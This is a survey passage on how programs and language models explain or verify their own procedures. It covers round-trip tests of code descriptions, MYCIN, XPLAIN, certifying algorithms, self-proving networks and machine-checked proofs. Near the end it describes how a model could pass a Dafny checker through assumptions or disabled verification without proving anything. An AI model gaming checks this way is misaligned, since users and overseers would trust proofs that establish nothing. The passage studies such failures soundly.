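Rice's theorem also rules out a general test of whether two programs compute the same function, so researchers who want to check a paraphrase have to rely on examples. In a round-trip test, a language model describes some code, a model rebuilds the code from the description, and the researchers run both versions on the same inputs. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, put this into a formula:

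```
RTC(x) = E_{y ~ M(x)} [ E_{x' ~ M⁻¹(y)} [ sim(x', x) ] ]
```

Here x is the original code, and y is the model M's description of it. M⁻¹, usually the same model with a different prompt, writes the code x' from y. The function sim measures how well x' matches x. E is an average, used because a model gives different answers on different attempts. For most of their experiments, Allamanis and colleagues set sim to 1 if the rebuilt code passed the original's tests and to 0 otherwise. For each piece of code, they generated three descriptions of at most 128 characters and rebuilt the code once from each description.

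A model might rebuild the code without help from the description, for instance by guessing it from the function's name. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "TODO: Implement." in place of the description, and subtracted the new score from the original to get what they called the lift. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 40.2%, with a lift of 30.4 points. PaLM 2-S scored 8.3%, with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help. On 5,961 pieces of code from 58 real projects, the average lift was 21.5 points for Gemini Pro and 7.0 for the smaller Gemini Nano 2.

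*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced IdentityChain, a test in which a model writes a program from a person's description, describes that program, writes a new one from its own description, and so on. The model is consistent if each program gives the same outputs as the one before, including the same error messages. A model can therefore pass with a wrong program, as long as it describes the mistake and repeats it. After the initial program, Min and colleagues replaced every function's name with "func" so that the model could not use the name as a clue. All eleven models, including GPT-4, were less consistent after five rounds than after one, by as much as 43.8%.

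Min and colleagues found that more accurate models were not necessarily more consistent, but Allamanis and colleagues found that round-trip correctness followed accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.96 on HumanEval. These findings are compatible because the round-trip test started from working code, and a model could pass only by producing working code at the end. Accuracy tests also measure whether a model produces working code.

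Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested eleven models' descriptions of 500 Python functions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rebuilt the code from every description, and the correctness score was the share of automatically generated inputs on which the original and rebuilt functions gave the same output. Gemini's own descriptions averaged 0.88, Kimi K2.5's averaged 0.87, and those of the much smaller Phi-3.5 Mini averaged 0.82.

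Running the code made a large difference. Dristi and Dwyer independently agreed on which description was more correct in 84 pairs. The round-trip score ranked the same one higher in 96% of those pairs, while Claude Opus 4.8, which read the code and the descriptions but ran nothing, chose the same one in only 60%.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. In *AfterVibe* (2026), a coding agent rebuilt changes to software from written specifications, and three graders compared its versions with the originals. The pass rate over 68 tasks ranged from 66.2% to 86.8% depending on the grader, and 54.4% of tasks passed all three.

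### When the behaviour survives and the procedure does not

Suppose a model reads Euclid's algorithm and describes it as finding the largest number that divides both inputs. Another model uses this description to write a slower program that tries each number from the smaller input downwards. The two programs' outputs match on any pair small enough to test, so the description gets a perfect score even though it omits Euclid's use of remainders.

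Something similar happened on a small scale in an example from Allamanis and colleagues. Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a fragment of a Python library that keeps count of the items in a moving window. One description left out a condition and another was wrong, and the code rebuilt from them failed. The code rebuilt from the third passed, but it used a slightly different method. The original only looks at the oldest item and relies on the window to drop it later, whereas the rebuilt code removes it immediately. Min and colleagues likewise tested only what a program outputs, not how much work it does to produce it.

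Dristi and Dwyer measure this freedom separately, as abstraction. Three models each write three programs from the same description, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between the nine programs. A description that leaves the method open gets a high score. Dristi and Dwyer consider such descriptions useful for some tasks, such as finding equivalent code in another programming language, but for someone who wants to know the procedure, a high score is a sign of missing information. Most of the modern models they tested scored fairly low, between 0.25 and 0.50, and Gemini often described the code step by step. So these models' descriptions often keep much of the procedure, but the correctness score would not reveal it if they left the procedure out.

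A round trip can succeed with a false description. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on code for designing circuits, gives a hypothetical case in which a model describes a multiplier as an adder and then, when asked for an adder, builds a multiplier, so the two errors cancel. Allamanis and colleagues worry that a model could recite the code instead of describing it and then copy it back, though they thought this unlikely unless someone trains the model to maximise the score. Having a different model rebuild the code, as Dristi and Dwyer did, makes cancelling errors less likely, but a good description may then fail because the other model misreads it.

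Well-known algorithms cause a different problem, because a model may recognise one and describe the standard version. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) tests for this by making small changes to programs before asking for a summary. One change made the code check whether a list had fewer than one item, but the summary still said it checked for more than one. The model also missed a change to part of Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for connecting the points in a network using links of the lowest total weight. A round trip on the unaltered code could not have revealed that the model was describing the textbook version instead of the code it was given. This may help explain why a collection of textbook algorithms did especially well among the 58 projects Allamanis and colleagues tested.

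Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, asked 15 models to work through compression programs, which shorten text so that another program can restore it exactly. The models often got one direction right but failed to recover the original text, even with a method that just counts repeated characters. Requiring an exact match catches small errors that a looser comparison might miss. But the test compares only inputs and outputs, so it cannot show whether a successful model followed the program's steps.

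A more direct approach is to compare the steps. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which one model rebuilds code from a written record without seeing the original. Another model then compares the two versions' steps, failure handling and invariants (conditions that must stay true throughout a run). This could catch the missing remainders in the Euclid example, but for now it is less dependable than the indirect approach because it relies on a language model's judgment. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) concludes that current models do not reliably judge whether two programs even compute the same function, especially when the programs are in different languages.

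### Neural networks do not receive their own text

A neural network's weights are the closest thing it has to a program text, but the network does not receive them as input. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its input is the text of the question. The weights determine how the model processes that text, but the model cannot look up its procedure in them the way the two-line Python program can look up its string.

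Someone could give a model a file of its own weights to read, much as Case's robot sees its own mechanism in a mirror. The file would be a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote as instructions. Researchers with the same list still need careful experiments to trace how a model adds two numbers, and there is no obvious reason why the model would find it easier.

Otherwise, a model has to describe itself from other sources. It might use its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input, if later parts of the network can detect what earlier parts did. It can reread its own outputs and draw conclusions from them, as any other reader could. Or it can repeat what it learned in training, including textbook methods and accounts of how language models work. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 probably came from training.

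## Explaining a decision from a record of the reasoning

A program can explain what it did without reading its own code if it keeps a trace while it runs and uses the trace to answer questions. Programmers built several such systems in the 1970s, and the best known advised doctors. The explanations usually described the program's steps correctly but often left out why those steps made sense.

### SHRDLU and its goals

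Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, carried out typed English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks. In the dialogue reproduced in *SHRDLU the Robot*, the user tells the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. To build the stack, it first has to move a small green pyramid off one of the red blocks.

Later the user asks the program why it picked up the pyramid, then asks "why" about each answer. The program replies that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, got rid of it to clear off the red cube, cleared off the cube to put it on a large green one, put it there to build the stack, and built the stack because the user had asked it to.

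*WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU* notes that SHRDLU's answers to "why" questions come from a tree of goals and subgoals. For example, clearing the red cube was a subgoal of moving it, which was a subgoal of building the stack. Each "why" moves one level up the tree, until only the user's command is left. The program also uses the tree to answer "when did you pick it up?", by naming the goal it was pursuing at the time.

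Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, remarked that SHRDLU "didn't really understand its own explanations". He distinguished the ability to recount and justify one's actions from having a model of oneself that one can reason with. SHRDLU's answers were true, but in Schubert's view a system should also be able to draw inferences from what it knows about itself, just as it does from what it knows about anything else. Such a system could use its answer about the pyramid to work out, for instance, that it would have saved a move if the red cube had been clear.

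### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the programmers got from experts. The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude what the organism was, then tried to determine whether their conditions were true by using other rules or asking the doctor.

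The explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question in the programming language Lisp. The team realised that doctors would find the rule useful too if they could read it in English. Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW. (His program TEIRESIAS also used such explanations to help experts correct the rules.)

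Translating the rules was fairly easy because programmers had built them all from about 60 standard parts. In Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations*, one rule ends like this:

```
(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

A template for `CONCLUDE` specifies what goes in each position: the object, the attribute, its value, how certain the conditions are, and how strongly they support the conclusion. The program can use this template to print that there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is Neisseria. It can also find every rule that could lead to Neisseria by checking the value position in each rule. A new rule made from the standard parts needs no new explanatory text.

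To answer questions about a particular patient, MYCIN kept a history tree. Each entry held a goal, the question or rules that the program had used to pursue it, and whether each rule had succeeded. If a rule's condition gave rise to a new goal, that goal went underneath. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. Here is one WHY exchange from Scott and colleagues, in simpler words:

```
Question  Did the patient catch this infection in hospital?

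Goal      Find the category of the organism.

Rule 37   IF   the organism is Gram-negative,
          and  it is rod-shaped,
          and  it can grow with or without oxygen,
          and  the patient did not catch it in hospital,
          THEN it is probably (0.8) one of the
               Enterobacteriaceae.

Reply     This will help to find the category. The first
          three conditions are already met, so the rule
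          now depends on the fourth.
```

(Gram-negative describes how bacteria react to a laboratory stain, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes E. coli.) If the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved up a level and printed that it needed the category to identify the organism with Rule 3. If the doctor asked HOW it had established the third condition, it moved down a level and cited Rule 27. For the Gram stain, it cited the doctor's own answer to question 11.

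MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found Rule 33. That rule requires a spherical organism, and this one was a rod, so the program had never tried it. MYCIN needed its rules as well as the record of its steps to answer this question, because Rule 33 was not in the record.

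However, MYCIN could read its rules but not its interpreter, the code that chose and applied them. So Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built their own knowledge of the interpreter into it. If a programmer had changed the interpreter without updating these routines, MYCIN would have described a method it no longer used. Smith's 3-Lisp avoided this problem by giving a program the processor's actual environment and continuation.

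### What the rules left out

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations came out as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. But when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, with a tutoring program called GUIDON, he was surprised by how little the explanations helped them.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), traced the problem to the rules. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule leaves this out. A student who asks WHY can learn that the child's age matters to the choice of drug, but not how.

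This gap matters when the rule should be broken. If an infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, a doctor who knows that the drug stains teeth can decide that stained teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN could not weigh the two harms, because the one that the rule prevents was not in the program. It was in much the same position as the person who changes Euclid's algorithm knowing only its steps.

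The rules also left the experts' strategy implicit. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 just before it checks that the patient is an alcoholic. The rule's writer chose this order so that the program would not ask about alcoholism in a child. But the rule lists both conditions in the same form, as if age were also evidence about the infection, so the program could not explain why the age condition was there.

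Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroids rule was number 543. The numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. A doctor might have invented a good clinical reason for that order, but it would have been a false explanation of MYCIN's behaviour.

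When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. He therefore did not think that the experts had a complete set of reasons in mind and had just forgotten to write them down. MYCIN diagnosed well without such steps, and Clancey thought that experts leave them out because they stay the same from case to case.

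An explanation can also help a student without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey notes that biologists had discredited this account, but that it remained a good way to remember the rule. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. Stained teeth explain the tetracycline rule, the drug's binding to bone explains the stains, and the theory of chemical bonds explains the binding, but most people are satisfied with the first explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) experimented with a program that adjusted the detail of its explanations to how much the user knew.

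One of the two remedies Clancey tried was a program that related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholics can breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat, and that their defences are weaker. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain.

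The other remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN that stated its strategy in general rules, such as one to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. Clancey's team had the complete text of the original rules but, like Naur's second group of programmers, still needed help from the people who wrote it. They consulted the rule authors for many hours to work out what the rules had been for.

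In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues saw a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead called it a design rationale written after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it correct.

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons from the start

William Swartout, then at MIT, tried to avoid having to recover a program's reasons afterwards. He worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous even slightly above the right dose. An early version could translate its code and its trace into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check for sensitivities, and that it was now checking for sensitivity due to calcium,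 but it could not explain why calcium matters.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports informal trials in which medical students and fellows used a program that recommended digitalis doses and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had known this when they wrote the code, but the program could run without that information. Swartout compared this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

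The trace also contained steps that meant nothing to a doctor. When a patient had an underactive thyroid, the trace showed the program adding the condition to one list and removing it from another, which was only bookkeeping. The important step, reducing the dose, appeared as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67.

An easy alternative is for programmers to write the explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the code. Swartout objected that someone can then change either the code or the text without changing the other, so the two can become inconsistent. The programmers would also have to anticipate every question.

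His own system, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program automatically and kept a record of how it had done so. It started with two kinds of medical knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes. Too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium and low potassium have the same effect. None of these facts tells a doctor what to do. That came from domain principles, such as this one:

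```
Goal       Anticipate harm from a drug.

Rationale  Some finding causes a dangerous change, and
           more of the drug causes the same change.

Method     If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose.
           Otherwise, keep it as it is.
```

The program writer began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating harm, it compared the rationale with the domain model and found that both high calcium and low potassium matched it. It produced a copy of the method for each finding, then broke down the steps until it reached basic operations such as multiplying two numbers. These operations made up the finished program, and the tree of goals above them recorded where each one had come from.

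XPLAIN answered "why" by reading from this tree. If a doctor asked why the program had requested the potassium level, the reply began with the goal, to anticipate harm from digitalis. It then gave the rationale with the matching facts filled in: low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to set the pace, and so does extra digitalis. It ended with the method, to reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

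The writer had derived the code from the same medical facts that appeared in these replies. If an engineer removed the link between calcium and the heartbeat and ran the writer again, the new program would no longer check calcium, and its explanations would no longer mention it. This guaranteed that the explanations matched the code, whereas prepared text can become outdated when code changes. But both could still be wrong. If the calcium link were false, XPLAIN would produce a mistaken program and a convincing justification for it.

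### What the approach cost

XPLAIN needed a working automatic programmer. Swartout at first thought this would be too difficult to build, so he planned to write the records of the program's development by hand. He later conjectured that most of the difficulty lay in representing the knowledge, and that once the representation was good enough for explanation, writing the program automatically was not much harder. XPLAIN reproduced only major parts of the old program, and it did not address choosing between possible implementations, backing out of dead ends or making the code efficient.

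Even a small case could need extra medical judgment. The facts about calcium and potassium do not determine whether a patient with both problems needs the dose reduced once or twice. For digitalis, the dose should be reduced twice, and the writer needed another principle to work this out. The method is also less useful for some medical rules, which Clancey noted rest on correlations that nobody can yet explain. A derivation of such a rule could only repeat that the correlation exists.

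Swartout and his colleagues continued the work in the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. In his earlier trials at MIT, the program's terms had confused some users. For example, it was unclear whether "stable" kidney function could mean stable but abnormal, and XPLAIN did not deal with such questions. The new project stored definitions of terms separately from facts and methods, in a form that the program writer could use to match a goal with a suitable method. Johanna Moore then added a planner that recorded how it had composed each explanation. If the user replied "Huh?", the system could look up what the explanation was meant to convey and explain it another way. These additions required engineers to write down still more knowledge before the system could give any advice.

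### Agents that use a language model

Language models now do much of the work of interpreting questions and phrasing answers, for which MYCIN needed a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns. A system still needs accurate information on which to base its explanations. *Self-Explanation in Social AI Agents* (2025) combines a language model with an explicit description of an agent that helps students in online classes connect with each other. The description sets out the agent's tasks, the methods it uses for each task, and the knowledge each method needs. When a student asks how the agent works, ChatGPT goes through the relevant parts of this description step by step and writes an answer.

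The developers evaluated the answers for correctness and completeness, and also used the system in a live class. Such an evaluation can find places where the language model misreads the description or leaves something out. It is a weaker check on the description itself, which people wrote separately from the agent's code, so the two can stop matching, as Swartout worried. A general description also cannot explain why the agent introduced two particular students, because that requires a record of what happened in their case.

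Many agents now keep detailed logs of their messages, the tools they used and the results, but explaining an outcome from such a log is hard. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. The best automated method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty is that a mistake counts as decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed, and a log doesn't show what would have happened after a correction.

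The same limit applies to a single decision. Suppose an agent built on a language model looks up a patient's potassium level, finds it low and recommends a lower dose of digitalis. If separate software writes the log, the log is good evidence that these events happened in this order. It is not enough to establish that the low potassium led to the recommendation, since the model might have recommended the same dose for any patient of that age. The log may also include a statement by the model that low potassium was its reason. This establishes that the model produced the statement, but whether such statements are faithful must be tested separately, for example by running the agent again with a normal potassium level and checking whether the dose changes.

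MYCIN's history tree did not have this problem because it recorded the rules that the interpreter had applied. A developer can partly avoid the problem by using coded rules to set the dose and the language model only to read the doctor's notes and phrase the reply. The log can then show which rule reduced the dose, but not why the model read a particular note as a report of low potassium.

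## Proving that a procedure or an answer is correct

A program can record its steps accurately and still produce a wrong result. One way to show that the result is right is to prove that the procedure works for every input, which requires a description of how the procedure works. Another is to prove only that one answer is right, using a certificate, which is extra output that makes the answer easy to check. Checking a certificate does not require a description of the procedure.

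### Euclid's algorithm, for every pair of numbers

To prove something about a loop, people usually look for an invariant, which stays true however often the loop runs, and for a quantity that keeps shrinking. Here are both for Euclid's algorithm, where a and b are the starting numbers:

```
Given     a and b, whole numbers above 0
Start     x = a, y = b
Repeat    while y is not 0, replace x and y
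          by y and the remainder of x ÷ y
Always    x and y have the same common divisors as a and b
Shrinks   y
Result    x is the greatest common divisor of a and b
```

The "Always" line is true at the start, when x and y are a and b. In each step of the loop, x = qy + r, where q is the quotient and r the remainder. Since r is x minus a multiple of y, y and r have the same common divisors as x and y, for the same reason that 54 could replace 252. So the line stays true after each step. The remainders shrink but never fall below 0, so the loop must stop. By then y is 0, which every number divides, so the common divisors of x and y are the divisors of x, the largest of which is x itself.

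Despite Rice's theorem, this short argument proves the procedure correct for infinitely many pairs, which no amount of testing could do. The proof also helps to locate the error when a change makes the procedure wrong. For example, halving 252 and 198 breaks the "Always" line, because 18 is not a common divisor of 126 and 99.

### One answer and its certificate

Suppose a program of unknown quality outputs 18 for 252 and 198, and adds the numbers 4 and −5. Anyone can check three lines of arithmetic:

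```
252 = 14 × 18
198 = 11 × 18
 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198
```

The top two lines show that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and the bottom line shows that no larger number does. If d divides both, it also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, and therefore their difference, 18, so d cannot be larger than 18. This proof holds whether the program used Euclid's method, looked the answer up or guessed it.

The check needs both parts because a wrong answer can pass one of them. The number 36 equals 4 × 198 − 3 × 252 but does not divide 198. The number 9, which the halving mistake produced, divides both inputs but is not a multiple of 252 plus a multiple of 198, because every such sum is a multiple of 18. The same is true of 2, the answer that Charton's network should give for this pair. Neither program could therefore have supplied a valid certificate for its wrong answer.

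A program can find the 4 and −5 by recording how to make each remainder from the two starting numbers:

```
54 = 252 − 198
36 = 198 − 3 × 54  =  4 × 198 − 3 × 252
18 =  54 − 36      =  4 × 252 − 5 × 198
```

This is the extended Euclidean algorithm. A user can check its last line without knowing the method or why a suitable pair of numbers always exists.

### Certifying algorithms

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that programs for complicated tasks should always produce certificates. Given an input x, a certifying program returns a witness w along with the usual output y, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the three together. Mehlhorn's slides of the same title set three conditions: a valid witness exists exactly when the output is correct, an elementary proof shows that a valid witness guarantees a correct output, and checking a witness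 is trivial.

The idea became important to Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher because of a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 the library gained a test for whether a network of points and lines is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that LEDA had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. They took some days to find the error. The algorithm had a sound published proof, but the program implemented the algorithm incorrectly.

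When LEDA answered that a network was planar, it already produced a drawing without crossing lines as evidence. The new version had to produce evidence for the opposite answer too. Kuratowski proved that every non-planar network contains either five points all joined to each other by separate paths, or three points each joined to three others in the same way. Mehlhorn and Näher's simplest method for finding one of these patterns was to go through the lines in turn and remove each one whose removal left the network non-planar. This method relied on the planarity test, so a bug in the test could still spoil the search. But the checker looks for the pattern directly in the original network, so it would reject a bad result.

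Users only need to understand why a network that contains one of the patterns cannot be planar, which is much easier than following the proof of Kuratowski's theorem.

A user cannot tell from a rejection what went wrong, since the output may be right and only the witness faulty. An acceptance is convincing only if the checker works, but checkers are usually far simpler than the programs they check, so people can sometimes prove them correct. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports that she and her colleagues had proved checkers from LEDA correct using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and an automatic code verifier.

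McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They proved that any deterministic program can produce a weak kind of certificate without becoming much slower, if there is a formal proof that the program is correct. This result is more useful in theory than in practice, because people most want certificates for programs that nobody has proved correct.

### Checking a program by running it again

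Some problems have no known short certificate, and many existing programs output only an answer. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) proposed checkers for such programs. A checker can select other inputs, run the program on them, and compare the results.

Suppose a program has to decide whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points, and it answers that they are different. To test this answer, the checker flips a coin and randomly shuffles the labels of G on heads or H on tails. It then runs the program on G and the shuffled network. If G and H are different, a correct program will always answer "same" after heads and "different" after tails. If they are the same, the program can't tell which network was shuffled, so its answer has only a one in two chance of matching the coin in each round. After 20 rounds, a wrong answer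 has less than one chance in a million of passing.

If the program answers "same" for networks G and H, the checker can run it repeatedly to find which point of G corresponds to which point of H, and then test that matching directly. A correct program always passes. The checker may or may not reject a program that is right about G and H but wrong about other networks.

The coin-flipping test is close to an interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a prover it does not trust. The verifier has limited computing power, while the prover may have any amount as long as it cannot predict the verifier's random choices. Interactive proofs exist for many problems that have no known short certificate.

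### Training a network to certify its answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, applied interactive proofs to neural networks. They start from the problem that accuracy is reported as an average, so a user who knows that a model gets 90% of algebra questions right still can't tell whether its answer to a specific question is correct.

In their set-up, people write a verifier V for a task and prove two things about it. Completeness means that some prover can always get a correct answer accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted with a probability above some small number s. The model produces an answer and then has to convince V. Its verifiability is the probability of success:

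```
ver(model) = Pr[ V accepts the model's answer y to x ]
```

Here x is a random input of the kind the model will receive. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β, which implies that it is correct on at least a fraction β − s of such inputs. Verifiability, like accuracy, is an average over inputs, so a self-proving model can still be wrong on some of them. But soundness holds for every input, so the user can tell which answers to trust.

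Amit and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The model outputs its answer and the two multipliers, and V checks them with the arithmetic from the previous example. V never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0. Following Charton's findings, they wrote the numbers in base 210, which has many prime factors, and trained on more small numbers than large ones.

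The experiments used several training methods. Transcript learning trains the model to reproduce examples that V has accepted, each consisting of the inputs, the answer and the multipliers. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own answers and multipliers, and training makes the ones that V accepts more likely. This method requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it started from a model trained on transcripts. Annotated transcripts also include some of the intermediate steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm.

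| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model answered almost every question correctly but failed to prove nearly four in ten of its answers. Verifier feedback helped, but that single run took more than a month on one graphics processor. Runs with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes each. For each limit on the number of steps in the training examples, the share of answers an annotated model proved was larger than the share of pairs that Euclid's algorithm finishes within that limit, which is more than one would expect if the model could only carry out the steps it had seen.

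The model writes the greatest common divisor before any of the steps or multipliers. A transformer of this kind cannot revise what it has already written, so the steps that follow cannot be how it found the answer. When V accepts the certificate, 18 is certainly right, even if the steps printed before the certificate are an unfaithful account of the model's procedure, because V doesn't read those steps. But the user has learned nothing about how the network got the answer.

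The method applies more narrowly than ordinary explanations do. Each task needs its own verifier and, in these experiments, its own model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes the reliance on hand-written verifiers and trains neural networks as verifiers instead. This could extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but a learned verifier does not come with a human proof of soundness.

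### Programs that come with machine-checked proofs

Language models can also write a program and try to prove it correct for every input. This is the stronger kind of proof again, with a computer checking each step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes the task as producing an implementation, a specification of what it should do, and a proof that the implementation meets the specification.

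In the programming languages Dafny and Verus, the writer supplies invariants like the "Always" line above and hints that have no effect when the program runs, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the writer usually builds the proof through a series of commands. *AlgoVeri* distinguishes a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus from a "search barrier" in Lean, where the difficulty is finding the proof.

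Clover (2023), an early system, had language models check a program, a formal specification and an English description against one another, partly by rebuilding one from another, as in the round-trip tests of code descriptions. Later benchmarks include *VERINA* (2025), *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and *VerifyThisBench* (2025), which covers code, specifications and proofs together.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that, by the spring of 2026, models could not yet reliably turn written specifications into verified code. The thesis presents its techniques as a partial solution. It argues that larger models, more attempts and more tools are not enough, and that progress depends on making better use of the verifier's feedback. During training, this feedback can teach a model to write better proofs. During a task, it can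 guide decisions about when to repair a failed proof, split the task up or stop. The newest models may do better, but users of verified code don't have to rely on a model's average success rate, because the proof checker tests each program separately.

The checker confirms that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Suppose the specification for a greatest common divisor program requires only that the output divide both inputs. A program that always outputs 1 meets this requirement, and a valid proof can show that it does so for every pair of numbers. The specification also has to require that no larger number divides both. Even then, a slow search through every smaller number satisfies it, as does Euclid's algorithm.

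A specification can also be empty. If it requires a correct result only for inputs that are both even and odd, every program satisfies it, since there are no such inputs. Dafny has legitimate features that let a programmer assume a statement without proof, switch off verification for part of a program, or declare that some code is implemented elsewhere. A model could use these to pass the checker without proving the difficult part. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which examines failures in verified code written by language models, cites the Dafny manual on all three features.

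People can search for such shortcuts automatically, but checking that a specification matches what somebody wanted is harder. A model that writes both the program and the specification can put the same misunderstanding into both, much as XPLAIN could with a false medical fact. The risk is smaller if a person writes the specification, or at least reads it carefully, and specifications are often much shorter than the code.

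### FOL and reasoning about proofs

In all these cases, something outside the program checks the proof. In the 1970s, Richard Weyhrauch at Stanford built FOL, a system that could also reason about its own methods of proof. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978) describes the system, which is named after first-order logic, a standard language for stating facts about objects and their properties.

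FOL keeps separate theories of different subjects. A theory of arithmetic is about numbers, while a metatheory is about the formulas and proofs in another theory. For example, "n + 2 = 7" belongs to arithmetic, but "'n + 2 = 7' is an equation with a numeral on the right" belongs to the metatheory because it describes a formula.

In Weyhrauch's example, a user tells FOL to assume n + 2 = 7 and wants to find n. One way is to build a proof within arithmetic. The user applies a theorem about subtracting the same number from both sides, simplifies, and gets n = 5. Every new equation needs another proof of this kind.

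The other way is to describe the solution method once, in the metatheory. The user defines what counts as a simple linear equation, gives a rule for calculating the solution (subtract the numerals if the equation has a plus sign, add them if it has a minus sign), and asserts that the result is a theorem. After that, a single command, `REFLECT SOLVE 1`, solves the equation on line 1. It works roughly like this:

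```
1  Switch to the metatheory and find the rule SOLVE.
2  Apply the rule to the actual formula on line 1.
3  Calculate the solution: 7 − 2 = 5.
4  Conclude that "n = 5" is a theorem.
5  Switch back to arithmetic and assert n = 5.
```

The last step uses a reflection principle, a rule for passing between a theory and its metatheory. If FOL proves in the metatheory that a formula is a theorem, it may assert that formula in the theory. Weyhrauch described the benefit as replacing proof in the theory with calculation in the metatheory. He suggested that FOL had, in effect, learned to solve simple equations by being told how, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker.

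A mistake in the metatheory would lead FOL to assert false statements about numbers. The definition of a linear equation therefore contains a condition that rules out n + 7 = 2, because FOL's numbers cannot be negative. The condition also rules out n + 2 = 2, which has the solution 0, but excluding a solvable equation is harmless. In this example the user asserted without proof that the method works. Weyhrauch thought "the teacher told me" could be a reasonable justification. He also described an alternative in which FOL uses the quick method but constructs the longer arithmetic proof if someone asks for a justification.

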